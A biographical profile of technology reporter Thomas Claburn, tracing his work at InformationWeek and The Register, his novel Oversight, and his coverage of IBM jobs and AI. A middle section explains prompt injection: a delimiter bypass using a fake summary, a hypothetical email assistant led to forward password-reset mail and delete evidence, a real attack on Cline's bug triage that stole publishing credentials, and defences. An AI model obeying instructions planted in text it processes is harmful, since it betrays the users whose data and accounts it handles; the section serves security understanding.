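# Thomas Claburn: a technology reporter's career from InformationWeek to The Register

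## Who is Thomas Claburn, and what did he do before The Register?

Thomas Claburn is a technology journalist in San Francisco. He is a senior reporter at The Register, a British technology news site, where he writes about software, cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Before that he was an editor at large at the American publication InformationWeek, a senior writing job with a broad remit and usually no editorial team to manage. He has also written two science fiction novels, directed an independent film and programmed mobile phone games.

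InformationWeek and The Register are trade publications for people who work in information technology. CMP Media launched InformationWeek in 1985. The magazine had about 220,000 print subscribers near the end of its print run, many of them on free promotional subscriptions. It published its last printed issue on 24 June 2013 and has continued online with news, analysis and surveys of the IT profession.

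The Register is a less polite publication. Mike Magee and John Lettice founded it in London in 1994 as an email newsletter called Chip Connection, and it became a daily online news source in 1998. Its emblem is a vulture, and its slogan, "Biting the hand that feeds IT", is a joke about how the trade press depends largely on advertising from the companies it covers. It has had a presence in San Francisco since 2002.

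### From film to technology writing

Claburn came to journalism from film and television. *Thomas Claburn*, a wry, undated author biography on the computer security news site Dark Reading, lists a master's degree in film production that he rates "not particularly useful". His early credits include the original treatment (a prose outline of the story) for *Killing Time*, a 3DO video game. He also sold a short story to the magazine *On Spec* and wrote the screenplay for an independent film, *The Hanged Man*, which he later directed.

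Claburn worked at some point as a naming consultant, inventing brand names for clients that included AT&T and Hewlett-Packard, according to Live Forever Club's *Thomas Claburn*, a third-party directory entry last updated in October 2024. The entry gives no dates for this work, so he could have done it before or alongside his journalism.

The directory entry dates his work in publishing from 1995, while his biographies at Dark Reading and on Everand, a digital reading service, date his writing about business and technology from 1996. Both dates may be right. Live Forever Club also lists him as a former production coordinator, without linking the job to a particular employer, and he may have done that work for a year before he began writing. This is a guess, which the biographies neither confirm nor rule out.

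It is more certain that he wrote for Wired, Salon, PC Computing, New Architect, Ziff Davis Smart Business and InformationWeek. Wired and Salon have a general readership, but the others were aimed at people who used computers at work or built things with them, and he has mostly written for those readers since.

### InformationWeek

Claburn's full title at InformationWeek was Editor at Large, Enterprise Mobility. "Enterprise mobility" is the industry's term for the phones, tablets and apps that companies give their staff. The magazine assigned subjects to other editors at large too, including cloud computing to his colleague Charles Babcock.

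None of these biographies includes his start or end dates there. He was on the staff in May 2015 and was reporting for The Register by February 2017, so he moved sometime between those dates.

An index page from InformationWeek (2015) gives a sample of what he was producing near the end of that period. It lists five articles under his byline in five days, each with a one-line summary and no names of the people he interviewed:

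| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2015 | Accidents involving self-driving cars, for which other drivers appeared to be to blame |
| 13 May 2015 | The Internet of Things World conference, where companies were working out which objects should get a network connection |
| 13 May 2015 | A package of hardware modules, software and cloud services for developers of Internet of Things apps |
| 15 May 2015 | A report by McKinsey and the Global Semiconductor Alliance, which found both excitement and uncertainty among companies building the parts for the Internet of Things |
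| 16 May 2015 | Google's newest self-driving prototypes, due on public roads in Mountain View, California, that summer |

Three of the five pieces concern the Internet of Things, the practice of putting ordinary objects and machines online, and the other two concern cars. None is about enterprise mobility in the narrow sense, so the "at large" part of his title evidently described his work better than the rest.

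The car stories are the closest of the five to AI. On Monday 11 May, Google disclosed that its self-driving Lexus vehicles had been in 11 accidents on public roads near its headquarters, according to Scientific American's *Google's Self-Driving Cars to Hit Roads, with Steering Wheels*. Nobody was hurt. Chris Urmson, who directed the project, wrote that "not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident." Claburn's article came out the next day with a more cautious summary, in which the blame only "appears" to lie with other drivers. One word is little evidence of Claburn's own caution, particularly since editors often write such summaries.

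His second car story followed Google's 15 May announcement, *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* (2015). In it, Urmson said a few of Google's purpose-built cars would leave the test track that summer with safety drivers aboard. Google limited the cars to 25 miles an hour to make severe injury less likely in a collision.

### *Oversight*

Claburn's second novel, *Oversight*, came out in the same year. His first, *Reflecting Fires*, came out in 2001. *Oversight* was published by Lot 49 Labs, which is also the name of Claburn's blog and website, so he seems to have published it himself.

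The book is a murder mystery set in San Francisco in the middle of the 21st century, in a society so commercial that silence costs money. Private detectives have become "information speculators". One of them, Sam Crane, investigates the killing of a scientist, Dr. Xian Mako. His only clue, a pair of antique spectacles found on the body, soon vanishes. The case grows to involve terrorists, a biological attack that causes blindness, and a corporate mogul who enrols Crane's comatose daughter in an experimental drug trial. The Publishers Weekly reviewer (*Oversight*, 2015) liked the book, found Crane's deep emotions its most absorbing feature, and thought the story more frightening because it felt "only one step away from today".

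That closeness to the present worried Claburn. He had started the book about seven years earlier, before Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, and he decided to finish it "before reality leaves fiction behind". He explained this in *Thomas Claburn*, an interview with the book review site Literary Titan, which is also where he talks most freely about how his reporting contributed to the novel.

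The novel's advertising was inspired partly by the film *Minority Report* and partly by his day job. He regularly covered Google and Facebook, and in his view both companies wanted above all to show each person the right ad at the right moment. He had also written a number of stories about ad blocking, and had found that a surprising number of marketers would rather people couldn't skip or block ads. He thought people were in a sense already living in the novel's hyper-commercial world and had become used to it.

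Claburn reported on patents and patent lawsuits. While searching for material on patents, he found one for Judah Moses' galvanic spectacles, a quack medical device, on a website about medical antiques. The spectacles became the starting point for the plot.

Claburn said he hoped the book would first entertain readers, then make them more aware of how technology changes them and affects society, for good and bad. "There's a lot to be ambivalent about," he said. He was talking about technology in general, and AI does not come up in the interview. He was considering a sequel about an environment "that's both computerized and weaponized" if the first book found an audience, but he was also considering a young adult fantasy and a collection of short stories.

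He also talked to Literary Titan about programming. He learned some BASIC, a programming language for beginners, at high school in the 1980s, then decided that he would rather write for people than for machines. "I'm still not sure whether I made the right decision," he said. By the time of the interview he had gone back to coding, partly because writing no longer paid as it once had, and had built several mobile apps. Everand credits him with two games, *Blocfall* and *Party Boss*. He said that apps paid about as poorly as books. But he found that coding and writing complemented each other because they call for very different states of mind, so he could switch when one was not coming easily.

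## What has he covered at The Register, and how did AI become a main subject?

Claburn had moved to The Register by 2 February 2017, when it published his article about failing Cisco network equipment. This account of his work there relies on what other people have recorded about it, not on the articles themselves.

### The Atom C2000 fault

Cisco had just warned its customers that a component in some of its products wore out early. Hutcheson (2017) dates the warning to 2 February in *Cisco - Issue with Clock Signal Component*. Failures could begin after about 18 months of operation, though Cisco's *Clock Signal Component Issue* predicted no noticeable rise until the third year. Units would fail without warning and would not restart. Cisco declined to name the supplier.

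Claburn next wrote about the subject on 6 February, in an article on Intel's Atom C2000, a low-power processor for small servers and network equipment. According to the headline, other companies besides Cisco were affected.

Smith (2017) explained the fault in *Semi-Critical Intel Atom C2000 SoC Flaw Discovered, Hardware Fix Required*. A clock signal is a regular electrical pulse that keeps the parts of a circuit in step. The C2000 sends one to the Low Pin Count bus, an old, simple connection for parts that need little bandwidth. Most manufacturers used that bus for the boot memory, which holds the first instructions a machine runs when switched on. If the clock signal stops, the processor can't read those instructions and the machine can't start. Because the processor is soldered in place, the owner has to replace the whole board or device.

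All processors wear out, but normally over a decade or more. Intel told The Register that the cause here was "a degradation of a circuit element under high use conditions" and that it would revise the chip. ServeTheHome's *Intel Atom C2000 C0 Stepping Fixing the AVR54 Bug* reported that Intel later did so.

It is less clear who got the story first. APH Networks' *Flaw in Intel Atom chip could crash servers, networking gear* reproduces an InfoWorld article that credits The Register. Smith gives the early credit to Paul Alcorn of Tom's Hardware, who noticed a remark about product quality on an Intel earnings call and traced it to the C2000. Smith doesn't say when Alcorn made that connection, so either outlet may have named the chip first. He credits The Register with getting Intel's explanation.

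### The 2023 feature on prompt injection

Six years later, in April 2023, The Register published Claburn's feature *How prompt injection attacks hijack today's top-end AI*. It covered a flaw that new hardware could not fix in large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. LLMs learn from text to predict and produce text. In a prompt injection attack, an LLM follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to process.

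Claburn based the feature on a phone interview with Simon Willison, an independent developer and researcher. In a blog note with the same title as the feature, Willison (2023) wrote that the article had "lots of direct quotes" from the call and that they "went pretty deep" into why the problem is so difficult. In *Why AI systems might never be secure*, Willison (2025) quotes a passage from The Economist that credits him and others with independently coining the term in the summer of 2022.

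A program that summarises text shows the flaw. Its developer writes an instruction, such as "summarise the text below", and the program adds the user's text underneath and sends both to the LLM as one prompt. If the user's text includes a sentence asking for a poem about a panda, the LLM may write the poem instead of the summary.

Willison tried this two weeks after the feature came out. A training course made with OpenAI had advised developers to put punctuation marks around the user's text so that the LLM could tell where it began and ended. In the course's example, the LLM summarised a request for a panda poem instead of writing the poem. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (2023), Willison got past the marks without changing them. He entered text that praised owls, supplied a ready-made summary ("Owls are great!") and asked for a poem about a panda. The LLM wrote the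 poem because the fake summary made the original task look finished and the request look like the next task.

The marks failed because an LLM has no separate channel for instructions. Software converts the developer's instruction and the user's text into a single sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model generates a likely continuation.

A stray poem is harmless, but Willison was worried about assistants that can act. In a talk six days after his note on the feature, published as *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript* (2023), he imagined an assistant called Marvin that reads and sends someone's email. A stranger emails Marvin, asking it to find messages about password resets, forward them and delete the evidence. Marvin is exposed to the attack because it has to read the email to do its job.

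He went through the usual remedies in the same talk. Developers could add a line telling the LLM to ignore any attempt to change its task, which he called "prompt begging", but an attacker can always counter it with another line. They could also use AI to screen the text going in or the answer coming out. He found this tempting but inadequate, because LLMs behave probabilistically. A filter that stops 99% of attacks fails as security, since attackers will keep trying until they find the other 1%. He contrasted this with SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles database commands into input such as a web form, and that engineers know exactly how to prevent.

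Willison's own proposal used two LLMs. One has access to the email account and other tools but never sees text from strangers. The other reads that text and has no tools. The first can ask the second to summarise an email, but it gets back only a label for the summary, such as "$summary2", which it can tell the program to display. Malicious instructions therefore never reach the LLM that could carry them out. Willison called this "a terrible solution" because it is fiddly to build and rules out many useful features, but he had nothing better.

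These are Willison's arguments, which Claburn reported but may not share. The security specialist Bruce Schneier reached much the same diagnosis a year later. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, he compared LLMs to the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who could whistle the right tone could make free calls. AT&T ended this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier saw no way yet of doing the same for LLMs, which are useful because the text they receive changes what they do.

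### Where the problem stands in 2026

Prompt injection is now much harder to carry out, but nobody has eliminated it. Willison has covered both developments in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*. In June 2026 he wrote about a public challenge to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. He took this as a sign that AI companies' training against such attacks was working, though he still would not trust an LLM with anything irreversible.

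The best result came in August, when Anthropic was making "auto mode" the default setting for most subscribers to Claude Code, its programming assistant. In this mode, a second AI model checks each action before the assistant takes it. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode.

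That is a striking result for the kind of defence Willison had dismissed in 2023. He wrote that he "would love to believe" it, but he wanted more independent confirmation first. He also described an attack he thought auto mode might miss, in which a software package includes instructions for the assistant to install a second, malicious package before running tests.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the result would fit a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. They were not fully independent, since they shared 72 scenarios, and real attackers repeat whatever works. In another test, Anthropic showed a clearly dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions, which is far better than the testers did but still short of the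 standard Willison set in 2023.

Some attacks have worked outside the laboratory. In March 2026 Willison described one against Cline, another programming assistant. Cline's developers used an LLM to sort bug reports, and the security researcher Adnan Khan found that it would follow instructions in a report's title. An attacker could use this to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The developers were slow to respond to Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version that installed an unwanted but fairly harmless program.

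Research from the same year suggests why training has not fully solved the problem. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that LLMs infer the source of a text partly from its style, so an attacker can imitate the style of the model's own reasoning. When the researchers changed the style of such text but kept its meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

OpenAI has also tried to limit the damage with Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It restricts the network connections through which an attacker could extract private data. Injected text can still mislead ChatGPT, but the chatbot has fewer ways to send data out. Willison liked this approach because it relies on fixed rules rather than an AI's judgement. In June 2025, he had similarly advised people in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* not to wait for LLM vendors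 to save them.

### The second Willison interview

Claburn interviewed Willison again nine months after the first feature. *Simon Willison interview: AI software still needs the human touch*, published in January 2024, covered many more topics. Willison (2024), in *Simon Willison interview*, listed copyright in AI training, the use of AI for programming, AI security and "a whole bunch of other topics".

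The copyright question is whether companies may train LLMs on other people's writing, pictures and code without permission. The programming question concerned work that Willison does professionally and Claburn does in his spare time. Willison's two-sentence note leaves out his answers, so it doesn't show his position on either question. The headline suggests that he wanted people to stay involved in the work, but it doesn't specify which work or how closely.

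The topics show a change in Claburn's reporting. The 2023 feature was about one security flaw, while this interview treated AI as a subject in itself, with legal, practical and security sides. Claburn also returned to Willison as a source. Only two of Willison's interviewers appear twice in his *9 posts tagged "interviews"*, which goes back to 2008, Claburn and Natasha Zouves of the television channel NewsNation.

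### IBM's 7,800 jobs

In September 2024 Claburn reported, citing unnamed sources, that IBM's AI could not replace about 7,800 staff. The number came from an interview IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave Bloomberg the year before. Ford (2023), in *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, reported that IBM had about 26,000 people in back-office jobs such as human resources. Krishna said he "could easily see" AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years. Thirty per cent of 26,000 is 7,800, so the figure was a rough forecast rather than a list of jobs to cut.

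Krishna soon softened his statement. In August 2023 he said the coverage had "slightly misquoted" him, according to Fortune (2023), and that IBM would leave jobs unfilled as people left them. At a conference that October he put the reduction in back-office human resources jobs at about 800 over three to four years, compared with about 8,000 new jobs in software engineering and sales. Fortune (2023) also reported him saying that nobody had lost a job in the process.

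IBM does not appear to have responded publicly to Claburn's report. It did comment that month on a round of layoffs that The Register had reported first. CRN's *IBM Starts New Round Of Layoffs* (2024) quoted a spokesperson who said the year's cuts would affect a "very low single-digit percentage" of staff and that IBM still expected to end 2024 with about as many employees as it began with. IBM did not discuss what its AI could do in that statement.

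Those layoffs are poor evidence that AI was replacing back-office workers. According to CRN, The Register reported that they mainly affected senior programmers and sales and support staff. The jobs IBM listed for its San Francisco cuts included an AI engineer and a data scientist.

In May 2025, Krishna told the Wall Street Journal that AI agents had taken over the work of a "couple hundred" human resources employees. He added that IBM's total employment had gone up. SlashGear's *IBM's 8,000 Layoffs Reveal The Harsh Reality Of The AI Revolution* quoted these remarks, though the number in its headline was much larger. In November 2025, IBM announced another round of cuts, which it again put at a low single-digit percentage of its workforce. It expected its American headcount to stay roughly flat, and Fortune (2025) reported that Krishna planned to hire more graduates.

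On balance, this record supports Claburn's report. Two years into a five-year forecast of 7,800 jobs replaced, IBM's chief executive was claiming a couple of hundred. But the forecast runs to 2028 and covers ordinary automation as well as AI, so IBM could still reach that number. The sources were also unnamed, so an outsider can't judge how much of the company they could see.

### Invented software, and the podcast

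Most of this AI coverage grew out of the subjects he already covered. In October 2024, his directory entry at Live Forever Club still described his beat as technology "with a focus on software and cloud computing". The only article it listed was a May 2024 piece on AlphaFold 3, an AI model that predicts the structures of proteins and DNA. The entry's summary of the piece mentions both flaws and promise.

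His article of 12 April 2025, *LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything*, covered both software and AI. Programmers usually use packages of code that other people have published, and the packages a program needs are called its dependencies. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can then publish malware under the invented name and wait for a person or a coding assistant to install it.

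The practice is called slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting* (Schneier, 2025) described it that same month as something attackers already do, although nobody seems to have reported an actual case by then. Like prompt injection, it exploits software that acts on text without checking its source.

The Register's podcast, Kettle, is a rougher measure of the change. The Register lists Claburn among the podcast's regular reporters. The episode notes give the topics and guests but not who argued what, so readers can't learn his opinions from them.

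He appeared in at least four episodes between June and November 2024, according to The Register's notes. On 21 June he discussed software after the American government effectively banned security products from the Russian company Kaspersky. On 1 August he discussed whether AI would ever repay what companies were spending on it, and the notes credit him with "a deep dive" into the question. The 10 November episode was about what a Trump presidency could mean for the technology industry. On 22 November he returned to AI after a bad week for it, with poor sales of AI computers and signs that AI was making untrained workers less productive.

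AI was therefore the subject of two of the four. It took up the whole of The Register's podcast episode of 9 August 2026, *Everything is crazy and, yes, you can blame AI*, which introduced him as "senior reporter Tom Claburn". The podcast covers the week's IT news, so this partly reflects a change in the industry rather than in him. He discussed three stories with the host, Brandon Vigliarolo, and the systems editor, Tobias Mann. These included what the notes call OpenAI's "invasion" of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the progress of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, towards matching closed American ones.

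The last was about advertisements written for the programs that collect web pages for LLMs rather than for people. Claburn had covered online advertising since his time at InformationWeek.
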